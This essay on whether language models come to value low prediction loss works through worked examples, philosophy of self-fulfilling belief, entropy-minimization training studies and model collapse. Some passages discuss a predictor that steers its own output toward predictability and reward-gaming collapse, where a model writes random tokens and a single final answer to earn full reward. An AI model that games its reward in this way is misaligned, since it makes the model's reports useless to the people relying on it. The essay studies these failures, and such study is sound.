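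Measuring how far a credence is from the chance, instead of how far it is from the truth, wouldn't always avoid the problem. Every credence in the handstand case would then be perfect, just as every prediction is calibrated on its own samples. But Carr imagines a variation in which the chance matches your credence if your credence is 0.79, and otherwise ends up 0.5 away from it. Someone trying to match the chance would choose 0.79, though nothing in the evidence supports that number.

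Konek and Levinstein accept that people who follow their standard will sometimes "leave accuracy on the table". They compare this to choosing a birthday present for your partner. You could guarantee that the present perfectly matches what your partner wants by buying socks and slipping your partner a pill that makes them want socks. Choosing a present based on what your partner already wants may produce a worse match, but it is still a good way to choose, because the present is supposed to suit the person. In the same way, a belief should become accurate by fitting the world.

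Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, is not persuaded. A car's market value doesn't depend on how the car came to have it, but a trader choosing between a new car and a used one should still consider that the new car will lose value once the trader buys it. Likewise, even if a belief gets no credit for making itself true, someone trying to acquire accurate beliefs has reason to consider what each belief would cause. I think Marxen is right about anyone whose goal is to acquire accurate beliefs. The sock example works because a present is also meant to please the person as they are.

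Marxen, however, mainly argues against the conditional standard. In a case called Painful Prep, Sony has to take a mathematics course that requires unpleasant preparation. The course will go well if he prepares and badly if he doesn't. He will prepare unless he becomes too pessimistic, and his history shows a 50% chance that he will avoid this. The sensible credence that he will do badly therefore seems to be 0.5.

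Marxen scores accuracy as minus the squared error, so 0 is perfect. A credence of 0.5 scores −0.25 whether Sony does well or badly. A credence of 1 that he will do badly scores 0 if he does and −1 if he doesn't. But if he were certain, he would almost surely skip the preparation and do badly, so the expected score is close to 0 (−0.02, for example, if certainty made failure 98% likely). The conditional standard thus rules out the credence that his history supports. Leap is less of a problem for that standard, because nothing in Bob's evidence favours a particular credence.

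Pettigrew replies that our intuitions about cases like Imps mislead us. We normally judge a belief by whether it fits the evidence, and this shortcut is reliable except in bizarre situations where the belief affects its own accuracy. Marxen answers that such situations are common. You may be unsure whether you will use your new toothbrush again, but if you were sure you wouldn't, you would throw it away, which would make you right. A teacher who was sure of missing tomorrow's class would email the students to say so, and would then have no reason to turn up.

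The philosopher James Joyce proposes a different repair, in which a more accurate alternative counts against a credence only if the alternative would still look best after the person had adopted it. This solves Imps, because if Emily denied that there was a child in front of her, the other ten children would all come out, and it would then be more accurate for her to believe that all eleven were there. But it doesn't help with Sony, because once he is certain that he will do badly, he almost surely will, so certainty still looks best. Marxen concludes that the mistake is to assume that rational belief aims at acquiring accuracy.

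These arguments are about what people should believe. A predictor that values low loss could aim to acquire accuracy even if rational belief does not, and it would then have a reason to make its own text predictable. It would have no such reason if it aimed to fit its predictions to a world it took as given.

### Predicting or deciding

Choosing among predictions that would each come true if made looks a lot like making a decision. Anscombe's example suggests the same about sampling, though she was not writing about computers. Suppose a model gives "odd" a probability of 10%, but the word follows the prefix in half of the stored passages. Training changes the weights, as the detective would correct her record. Now suppose the model is writing, and the software produces "odd" half the time despite the 10% probability. A programmer would look for a fault in the sampling code and leave the weights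 alone, as a shopper who bought the wrong item would correct the purchase and not the shopping list.

David Velleman argued in the 1980s that a decision is a kind of belief. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains the theory using the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat inclined to do each. Velleman thinks people want to know what they are doing, which gives them an extra motive to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin comes to believe she will go to bed, this extra motive may be enough to make her go, and the same is true of staying up. On this theory, her decision is the belief that makes itself true, provided she knows it works this way.

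Velleman says that someone whose prediction makes itself true has epistemic freedom, meaning that she can affirm any of several incompatible things "without risk of being wrong". She has this freedom even if the evidence shows what she will do. Velleman adapts an example from Anscombe in which a doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse goes wherever the doctor says. The doctor may already know where the patient will go, but a different prediction would also have been correct. In the lecture handout *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between this kind of openness and a future that the laws of nature leave undetermined. Velleman claims only that we have the first kind.

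A language model under plain sampling is in a similar position, since it would be correct whether it predicted "sunny" at 100% or "rainy" at 100%. But Velleman's theory also requires the predictor to have a motive that makes her beliefs come true and to know about it, as Tamsin does. A model's predictions come true because of the sampling software, whether or not the model represents that fact.

Fernandes objects that Velleman's theory justifies a belief only after it has been formed. Once Tamsin believes she will go to bed, she has evidence that she will, but this doesn't justify forming the belief in the first place. Fernandes argues that the theory relies on an unstated assumption that people can believe at will, an ability at least as puzzling as the feeling of freedom the theory was supposed to explain.

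Acquiring a true belief also differs from believing what is true. You usually can't show that a belief would be true without showing that the thing believed is so, but you can when the belief is self-fulfilling. Tamsin may know that "I will go to bed" would be true if she believed it, yet have no reason to think she will go to bed. If belief aims at what is true, her knowledge doesn't entitle her to believe whatever she likes.

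Isaac Levi argued that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. In the strong form of this claim, people who are still deciding what to do can't have any degree of belief about what they will choose. Levi's argument relies on the standard way of measuring degrees of belief, by the bets a person would accept. If someone offers Tamsin good odds on going to bed, she may go to bed to win the money, so the bet changes what it was supposed to measure. Fernandes replies that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure belief here, and that Tamsin can still estimate her choice from how committed she feels and use the estimate to make other plans.

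Fernandes prefers the weaker requirement that each option remain a serious possibility for the person deciding. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, which answers objections from Wlodek Rabinowicz, points out that a probability of 1 need not rule out the alternatives. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the proportion of heads has a probability of 1 of settling at one half, but it could still fail to do so.

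Software can read a language model's probabilities directly, so nobody needs to infer them from bets. Softmax also gives every token some probability, so the output doesn't rule out any option. The weaker requirement therefore creates no difficulty for a model that predicts and decides at the same time. But if Levi's strong claim is true, a model that was deciding which token to write couldn't have degrees of belief about that token, and its output probabilities would have to be something else.

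Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each answers. If you predict that you will lose a tennis match, you are answering whether you will lose, and your reasons are evidence, such as your opponent's skill. If you decide to throw the match, you are answering whether to lose, and your reasons are whatever you see in favor of losing. Either way you expect to lose, but evidence that you will decide something, however strong, does not amount to deciding it.

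Hieronymi argues, against Levi's strong claim, that people can be certain of what they will choose while they are still choosing. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgment completely. You may still have to work through the reasons before you decide. As you come to see them, your confidence in the prediction should grow, and you don't need to set it aside. A decision would be pointless if you believed it couldn't affect the outcome, but you can be certain of an outcome because you are certain of the decision that will bring it about.

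By this test, a loss-valuing predictor is making a prediction if it gives "sunny" a high probability because similar passages usually continue that way. It is deciding what to write if the reason is instead that writing "sunny" every time would make it more accurate.

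## If accuracy is measured against the model's own output

A loss-valuing predictor needs a referent, the text or event against which it measures its accuracy. The most immediate candidate is the token it is about to write. With this referent, the predictor's score is its self-loss, so we can derive its behaviour from which predictions lower that loss.

Suppose that every training text is two tokens long. The first token is A or B, and both are equally common. After A, the second token is always the same. After B, it is one of four tokens, all equally likely. Let a be the probability that the model gives to A, and assume for now that its predictions for the second token match the data and stay fixed. The expected self-loss over the whole text is

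h(a) + (1 − a) ln 4,

where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) is the entropy of the choice between A and B. The other term is the probability of writing B multiplied by ln 4, or 1.386 nats, which is the average loss on one of four equally likely tokens.

| Probability of A | Self-loss, first token | Self-loss, second token | Total self-loss | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | infinite |
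| 0.2 | 0.500 | 1.109 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.464 | 1.897 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The data loss is lowest when the model writes A with probability 0.5, the true frequency of A. The self-loss peaks at 0.2, where all five possible texts are equally likely, and falls to zero when the model always writes A.

### Three predictors

A consequence-blind predictor chooses its prediction as if the choice had no effect on the outcome. If a is 0.5, it assumes that A will come up half the time and picks the probability that would score best against that frequency. Because the log score is strictly proper, that probability is 0.5. Every value of a is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is correct given the effects of making it. A consequence-blind predictor therefore has no reason to change a, and keeps whatever value it had after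 training. Bob, whose confidence sets his chance of clearing the chasm, is in the same position under the unconditional standard.

This result depends on plain sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gives A a probability of 60% writes it 69% of the time. If the model raised its prediction to 69% to match, it would write A 84% of the time, and after another correction it would write A 96% of the time. At this temperature, the prediction matches the output frequency only at 0%, 50% and 100%. So even a consequence-blind predictor could drift into certainty if it kept adjusting to its own output.

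A myopic predictor minimizes only the loss on its present prediction, but it does account for its effect on the token it is predicting. Its loss on the first token is 0.693 nats at a = 0.5 and zero at a = 0 or a = 1, so certainty on A and certainty on B are equally good by its objective. If it settles on B, it will incur 1.386 nats on the next token, but its objective doesn't include that loss.

A far-sighted predictor also counts the later loss, so it steers to A. Always writing B would leave its total loss unchanged at 1.386 nats. But suppose it can change its prediction only in small steps that each lower the total loss. If it started with a probability of A below 0.2, it would move towards B and get stuck there.

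Myopia is different from consequence-blindness, because a predictor could optimize its accuracy on every later token and still be consequence-blind. It would then leave a at 0.5. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes both from cognitive myopia, which means not thinking about the future at all. A model that predicts chess moves benefits from working out the opponent's replies, even if it optimizes only its prediction of the next move. Evidence that a network plans ahead therefore doesn't show that it would steer. A comment on the essay describes a case much like A and B and points out that training on stored text gives no incentive to choose the easier branch.

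To steer, a far-sighted predictor also has to estimate how much entropy will follow each token it might write. The calibration procedure of Cao and colleagues requires the same estimate. This estimate is trivial with A and B, but could be very hard over hundreds of tokens.

### Any certain text will do

The far-sighted predictor chooses A only because we held its later predictions fixed. If it can also choose what to predict after B, it can give one of the four tokens a probability of 1, and that text then has a self-loss of zero too. Any of the five texts can have a self-loss of zero in this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens, and a model that was certain of any one of them would have a perfect score. A correct proof and a thousand copies of the same word would score equally well, because the score depends only on how certain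 the model is of its text.

Something else, such as another goal or the model's initial probabilities, would have to determine the content. A predictor whose goal was certainty, but which otherwise changed as little as possible, would probably make its most likely text certain. Its output would look like that of an ordinary model at a very low temperature. Low-entropy text often reads as repetitive, as Cao and colleagues note. But repetition isn't evidence of this goal, because an ordinary predictor also produces such text when the software always picks the most likely token.

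The result also depends on whether the predictor minimises its total loss or its average loss per token. At a = 0.5, the two-token text has a total self-loss of 1.386 nats, or an average of 0.693 per token. If the model then adds eight tokens that it predicts with certainty, the total stays the same but the average falls to 0.139. Minimising the total favours stopping early, because every uncertain token adds to it, while minimising the average favours padding the text with predictable tokens.

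### Accurate predictions and predictable surroundings

A forecaster in a desert can achieve a very low log loss with little skill by predicting sunshine every day. Someone who values accurate prediction might care only about the excess loss caused by a poor fit, while someone who likes predictable surroundings cares about the entropy of those surroundings.

After B, a model that gives each of the four tokens a 25% probability has a loss of 1.386 nats and an excess of zero, because no prediction could do better. Minimizing the excess alone would give no reason to avoid B. But a model's excess on its own samples is always zero, so when accuracy is measured against those samples, valuing low loss amounts to preferring predictable text.

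Quintin Pope, a researcher who has criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments about the dangers of AI, cited human vision as evidence against the hypothesis that a system trained to make correct predictions comes to value making them. The visual cortex seems to learn partly by predicting what the eyes are about to see, yet hardly anybody sits in a dark room to make those predictions more accurate.

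One objection was that people sometimes want less to happen around them, like a student who can't bear several conversations at once in a classroom. Pope accepted that some of the brain's reward signals may track predictability, so that people can learn to dislike chaotic scenes, but still thought few people give predictability much weight. Another objection was that Yudkowsky had made a different claim. He suggested that a system trained hard to predict humans might come to like things that resemble humans but are much easier to predict. The human parallel would be liking sights that are easy to predict, which is more plausible than wanting a perfect prediction record.

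The dark room example is weaker evidence about accuracy than it looks. A person who valued a good fit between predictions and events would gain nothing from a dark room, where there is little to predict. People also have other drives, such as hunger and curiosity, that could outweigh a liking for predictability, but a network trained only to predict might not have those drives.

A similar puzzle, the dark room problem, arises for the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that organisms act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is the log loss of the organism's model on what the organism senses. If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark room and stay there? Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discussed the problem in 2012. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith,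 who concludes that perception and action must serve some purpose besides reducing surprise.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply, that the objection confuses the entropy of the states an organism finds itself in with the organism's surprise given its own model. That model includes expectations, inherited or learned, about the states the organism normally occupies. People expect light, food and movement, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them however little happened in it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that it might not surprise a bat.

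Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 1% to spending any particular hour in the dark. Each hour in the dark then carries 4.6 nats of surprise, however quiet it is. This holds only if the 1% stays fixed. The predictor in the A/B example can change the probabilities used to score it, so if it gives a text probability 1, that text has zero surprise.

Even with fixed probabilities, a language model predicts each token from the prefix, so entering a predictable passage adds to its loss only once. If it writes a token with a probability of 1% and is then certain of the next 1,000, its total loss is 4.6 nats. The same amount of ordinary text, at 2.5 nats per token, would have a total loss of about 2,500 nats.

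The reply also relies on expectations that function as preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explicitly gives its simulated agents prior preferences over what they sense, and finds that the best outcome depends on whether the agents have these preferences. Another suggestion is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and other benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that sought dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about ending up in its usual state. Similarly, aiming for low surprise would not determine which predictable text a language model writes.

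### Training models to lower their own entropy

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to make their own output more predictable. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used entropy as the only training signal. They reasoned that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. They trained on 35,000 mathematics problems and 25,000 programming problems, without the answers.

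In one method, a form of fine-tuning, the model writes a response and the software adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of each next-token prediction. The other method uses reinforcement learning and gives a higher reward to responses with lower entropy as a whole. In the A/B example, fine-tuning behaves like the myopic predictor and reinforcement learning like the far-sighted one. At a = 0.5, fine-tuning doesn't push the score of A up or down on average, because it doesn't count the entropy after B against choosing B. Reinforcement learning does count it, and pushes the score of A up with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.347.

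With a Qwen model of 7 billion weights, both methods raised the average score on five sets of mathematics problems, from 24.9% to 40.2% with fine-tuning and to 42.9% with the better of two versions of reinforcement learning. Two standard methods that used the correct answers reached 42.1% and 43.9%. The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning doesn't show that steering helped, since the model wrote four responses per problem for reinforcement learning and only one for fine-tuning. The researchers also used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement learning runs, which matters a great deal.

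The gains depended on the model and the task. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, scores barely changed on some mathematics tests and fell from 22.4% to about 19% on another, while training on correct answers clearly improved its scores. On predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, a Qwen model scored 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after it.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for success. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must track correctness on the task. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and on each problem it always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. If training makes the model always give its more likely answer, accuracy rises to 100% on the first problem and falls to zero on the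 second. Average accuracy improves only if problems of the first kind are more common.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained a Qwen model for only ten steps on a single problem. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. The training didn't use the problem's answer, but the researchers needed answers to choose the problem, because they looked for one that the model solved only some of the time. Runs that differed only in their random seed could also differ by a factor of two in their average score on mathematics.

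If the model had already seen the test problems, lower entropy might only help it recite memorised solutions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* checked this by training a new model with 7 billion weights from scratch on data that excluded test material, and still found substantial gains.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, for example, groups responses by meaning and minimises the entropy over the groups rather than over tokens. If the four tokens that can follow B were synonyms, the entropy over meanings would already be zero after B, so a predictor minimising it would gain nothing by choosing A over B. The method raised a Qwen model's mathematics score from 33.7% to 51.6%.

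### Collapse

With longer training, the gains usually disappear. Gao and colleagues found that mathematics scores peaked at around step 10 and then declined, although entropy kept falling. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three related rewards. Most models improved for about 20 steps, then declined until they scored below their starting point. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, with only a small improvement in reasoning. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during training. A model is often uncertain where these words occur, so lowering its entropy removes some of its chances to switch to a different line of reasoning. Models that were already instruction-tuned started with lower entropy and gained little.

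In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own output. One was the entropy of each prediction, which Prabhudesai and colleagues also used in their 2025 method, RENT. All five rewards eventually made performance worse, even with the most stable settings they could find. A reward based on the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards based on average entropy led to padding with repetitive text, because predictable tokens lower the average.

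He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the training only strengthened the answer the model had initially preferred, right or wrong. This resembles the predictor that takes small steps from wherever it starts. Even so, training on six problems, again one at a time, led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong, even though its most confident answers to the six were mostly wrong.

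Agreement between answers is another way to measure certainty. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a Qwen model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that gave the most common answer. When the model trained this way on about 17,000 competition problems, its scores on other tests initially rose about as fast as when it was rewarded for correct answers. The scores peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. Because the reward counted only the final answers, only those had become predictable. The model was now writing essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

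*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model after 846 steps of similar training. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Because all its attempts agreed, it received the full reward.

A model ends up giving one answer to all the problems, even though agreement on each problem separately would earn the same reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the weights that the problems share. In Ding's simplified version, each problem has two possible answers, and the software draws three samples and rewards the majority answer. If the model gives an answer probability p, the average push on that answer's score is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative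 when it is below, so on each problem taken alone, the model moves towards the answer it already favours.

If the model also has a weight that shifts the answers to all problems in the same direction, that weight receives a training signal from every problem. With N problems, the weights specific to one problem receive only 1/N of the total signal. With more problems, the model therefore takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, but the shared shift grows just as fast. It grows as long as the problems are undecided, with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79. If there are enough problems, the shift overturns the model's preferences on individual problems before they have settled.

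The critical number of problems is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the coupling, which is how strongly the shared weight affects each problem. For a coupling of 0.1 and starting probabilities of 62% and 38%, the critical number in Ding's simulations is about 500. Ding and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems and went wrong with 512 or more, but the match doesn't confirm the formula because the coupling of 0.1 was chosen arbitrarily. In a more direct test on a small network, blocking the shared direction completely prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

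These experiments show what happens when an objective rewards certainty. They don't show that a pretrained model already has low self-loss as a goal, because in every case the researchers put the objective into the training software, which changed the weights to suit it. Even after such training, a model may just have sharper probabilities without valuing predictability.

Braverman and colleagues and Cao and colleagues found that, by contrast, the entropy of models that have only been pretrained tends to rise as they write. Ten training steps were enough to make one of these models far more predictable, which suggests that it could have written predictably with only slightly different weights. These results are evidence against a myopic or far-sighted predictor that acts to lower its self-loss, though such a predictor might also lack the skill to do so. They are not evidence against a consequence-blind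 predictor, which would keep the probabilities it learned in training and write exactly as a model without the goal would.

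## If accuracy is measured against the training data

A predictor that values low loss could also measure its accuracy against its training data. That data stays the same whatever the model writes, so the model can no longer get a perfect score just by being certain of something.

In the example with two-token texts, half of the training texts start with A, which always has the same continuation, and half start with B, which has four equally likely ones. If the model gives A a probability of a, its expected loss on the first token, measured against the training texts, is −0.5 ln a − 0.5 ln(1 − a). This is lowest at a = 0.5, so a myopic predictor keeps the true frequency, as does a consequence-blind predictor. If the loss were measured against the model's own output instead, the myopic predictor would put all its probability on either A or B.

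A far-sighted predictor would still steer a little, because it also counts the loss of ln 4 that follows B. Its total expected loss is

−0.5 ln a − 0.5 ln(1 − a) + (1 − a) ln 4,

which is 1.386 nats at a = 0.5 and falls to a minimum of 1.183 at a = 0.756. So it would write A about three-quarters of the time, accepting a worse first prediction in exchange for an easier second one. If it cared only about excess loss, it would again have no reason to steer.

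These calculations assume that the training data contain a definite answer for every prefix. Whether they do depends on what "the training data" means.

### Corpus, distribution and procedure

In the narrowest sense, the training data is the particular set of documents the developers stored. A prediction is then accurate if it matches how often each token follows the prefix in those documents. If the prefix "On Tuesday in Leeds the weather today is" occurs once, followed by "rainy", the accurate prediction is 100% for "rainy". Most long prefixes occur only once, so a predictor that was accurate by this measure would mostly recite its documents.

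Statisticians would usually treat the corpus as a sample from a wider distribution of texts. The sentence about Leeds could have continued differently, so the accurate prediction for "rainy" is its frequency across all the texts the same source might have produced, perhaps 45%. Developers estimate how well a model fits this distribution by computing its data loss on documents they kept out of training. A model that memorised "rainy" at 100% would do badly on those documents.

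There is only one web, and it is unclear which other texts it might have contained. The crawler could have started a day later, people could have written different things, or different people could have been online. To choose between these possibilities, we need to describe how the corpus came about. "The training data" can therefore also mean the process that produced it, including the people and programs that wrote the text, the websites that published it, and the developers' methods of downloading and filtering it.

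### The camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, imagines a model that predicts what a security camera in a diamond vault will show. *Conditioning Predictive Models* applies the idea to language models. Their "camera" is the whole route from the world to the training data: things happen, people write about them online, software scrapes and filters the pages, and a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. The world affects the training text only through this route, so a very good predictor would need a model of both the world and the route. (A camera can also show something false, which matters more if the referent is the world itself.)

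On this account, the model should predict how a prompt would continue if the text had entered the training data in the usual way. It treats the prompt as evidence, first inferring the circumstances that probably produced it and then predicting what such circumstances would produce next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a prompt in which one of its authors, Evan Hubinger, moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he wanted to be closer to family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

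The inference also depends on the route. Suppose that 99% of the relevant web pages are news reports and 1% are satire, and that a certain headline has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on any given news page and a one-in-a-thousand chance on a satirical one. Given the headline, the probability that the page is satire is

(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) = 91%.

If the developers' filter removes 95% of satirical pages, the chance that the headline is satirical falls to 34%, and an accurate model should usually continue it as a serious news story. The accurate prediction changes because the procedure for selecting the training data changed, even though the world and the headline are the same.

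*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes an informal trial with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems behave as intended), the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming an organisation that works on the problem, the model wrote the introduction to a paper that claimed to present one. We would expect this from a model that infers what sort of document it is in. But the trial used only one sample per prompt, from a fine-tuned model, and a looser association between technical reports and confident introductions could explain the result just as well.

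### A prefix that no document contains

Suppose a corpus contains thousands of addition problems, none with numbers above 999. Two models give the same probabilities on all of these problems, so their data losses are identical. On larger numbers, one model adds correctly and the other always answers 0. If a user types "4512 + 2379 =", the first model answers 6891 and the second answers 0.

If accuracy is measured against the corpus, there is no accurate prediction, because the prefix never occurs in it. If it is measured against the distribution the corpus was drawn from, and the source is a worksheet program that never uses numbers above 999, the prefix has a probability of zero, so there is no accurate prediction in that case either. If the source does produce problems with larger numbers, but very rarely, the distribution contains an answer, but we can't learn it from the corpus.

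If we measure accuracy against the procedure that produced the training data, the correct answer depends on how this problem might have got there. A teacher may have typed it by hand, in which case the answer is probably 6891, or it may have come from a faulty program that prints 0 whenever a number has four digits. The stored problems are compatible with both origins, so we can't determine the answer without making assumptions about how the text was produced.

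The training data therefore don't determine the loss on new prefixes. To make a definite prediction, a learning method needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. A bias towards simple rules would favour the model that adds correctly. For a loss-valuing predictor, the bias could also affect what it counts as accurate. Two such predictors with the same corpus could give different answers to the four-digit problem, and each could be right according to how it extends the data.

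This is less of a problem for ordinary text, because developers typically run most documents through a model only once. Nearly every passage is new when the model reads it, so a low loss shows that the model's patterns extend to new text from the same source. But that loss is an average over ordinary passages. It is weak evidence about the model's predictions on a strange prompt, where different ways of extending the data are most likely to give different predictions.

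A strange prompt also has the obvious explanation that somebody wrote it as a prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model might infer this and predict how that person would have extended the prompt, instead of what would follow if the text were genuine. Or the model might infer that it wrote the text itself. Its own mistakes could reveal this, as in the example of the cryptographic hash. For instance, a model asked for the two prime factors of a very large number may write a wrong pair and then find that their product is wrong. If it infers that it is predicting its own output, any continuation is correct and the training data no longer constrain it.

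What counts as accurate then depends on what the model treats as its "camera", the process that turns the world into its training data. The camera could be a specific physical process, such as the crawl and filters that produced the corpus. A user's prompt never went through that process, so the accurate prediction is how the text would have continued if it had. Even then, it may be unclear what the camera covers, such as whether it includes pages that nobody has written yet.

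Alternatively, the model could treat the source of its data as unknown and try to predict any stream of text that resembles what it has seen. A chat window containing its own words might then qualify, and the model would again be predicting its own output. Partly for this reason, *Conditioning Predictive Models* aims for models with a fixed, physical camera. It also warns that a model open to any source might come to believe that its data come from a simulation, and whoever ran such a simulation could influence its predictions.

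### When the corpus contains the model's own text

Training data collected from the world can still include the model's own writing, because people post it online and crawlers collect it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that the training data are then no longer causally independent of the model's behaviour. Within a single training step, a stored token is still a fixed target, because today's prediction can't change a page the model wrote last year. But that page depends on last year's predictions, and repeated rounds of writing and training can lead to very different outcomes.

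If a model repeatedly writes one token after a fixed prefix and trains for one step on that token, it tends to become nearly certain of a single token and stay that way. This happens because, although training on its own samples doesn't favour any token on average, chance still moves the probabilities, and moves them less as the model approaches certainty.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the same drift with a fair die. If we roll it ten times, there is a 16% chance of never getting a 2. If that happens and we reweight the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating this process eventually leaves a single outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. In the weather example, 60% of runs would end up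 producing only "sunny", 30% only "rainy" and 10% only "odd". With ten samples per round, the average chance that two draws differ falls by a tenth each round, from 54% at the start to 19% after ten rounds.

The drift has no goal, although its end state looks just like that of a predictor optimising for low self-loss. Unlike rewarding the majority answer, the drift doesn't favour the more likely answer.

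Suppose instead that the model predicts a number n and the software then trains it to predict n + 1. A model that starts at 5 moves to 6, then 7, and never settles, because no number equals itself plus one. If the software counts modulo 10, so that 0 follows 9, a model that fully adopts each new target cycles through the ten digits forever. But a model that gives each digit a 10% probability is at a fixed point, because adding one leaves that distribution unchanged. A model that moves only part of the way towards each new distribution approaches this point, where its loss is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, the highest possible entropy for ten digits. This kind of loop can therefore make the output perfectly predictable, make it as unpredictable as possible, or never reach a stable answer.

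A predictor with information about the loop might try to exploit it. Suppose a nearly identical copy of the predictor wrote part of its corpus. The predictor's present prediction can't affect what the copy wrote, but it is evidence of what the copy wrote, because the two work alike. Causal and evidential decision theory agreed about Bob's jump, but they disagree here. Causal decision theory treats the stored text as fixed. Evidential decision theory could favour a highly predictable answer, because if this model chooses it, the copy probably did too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this possibility for models that predict their outputs will be highly correlated.

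Developers could avoid these loops by arranging models in generations. Generation 0 trains only on human text, and each later generation trains only on text from people and earlier generations. Any chain of models predicting other models then ends in human text, so each generation has one definite distribution to match. A model might still need information about its place in the order, because otherwise it could reason as if its text were going to train its own copies.

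The web isn't sorted this way. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies the problem mathematically by letting an adversary add a generator's past outputs to the examples it learns from. Some of the results support what developers already do, such as cleaning the data, filtering outputs, and watermarking (hiding a detectable pattern in model-written text), while others show that these measures can fail.

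### Model collapse

When each model trains on text from the one before it, what it should predict is clear, but it can still inherit the earlier model's errors. Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting decline model collapse. At first, models lose rare kinds of text. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation of the model on text from the previous one. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, a method that looks for high-probability continuations, so some of the lost variety may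 have come from beam search rather than retraining.

The results are less dramatic than the name "model collapse" suggests. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that perplexity on real text in this experiment rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. When one group retrained an image generator partly on its own pictures, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. That group called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence that collapse could be avoided.

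Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst forecasts unrealistically assume developers throw away all their real data after every round. They still regard the loss of rare text as a real threat. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already found that the error keeps growing if synthetic data replace real data, but levels off if the two accumulate together.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive the exact error for a simplified model that estimates token frequencies after a single prefix. In each round it sees n tokens, of which a fraction α on average are fresh human text and the rest come from the previous model. The error R is the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If n and α stay the same, then in round t

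R(t) = R(0) + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² × R(t − 1).

R(0) is the error of the first model, which saw only human text. It reappears in every round because each new sample is finite. The other term is the inherited error, which shrinks as the share of human text grows. For the 60 / 30 / 10% weather distribution and 1,000 tokens per round, the formula gives these long-run errors:

| Fresh human text per round | Long-run error | Multiple of first model's error |
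|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.026 | 48 |
| 10% | 0.0028 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 0.00072 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0.00054 | 1 |

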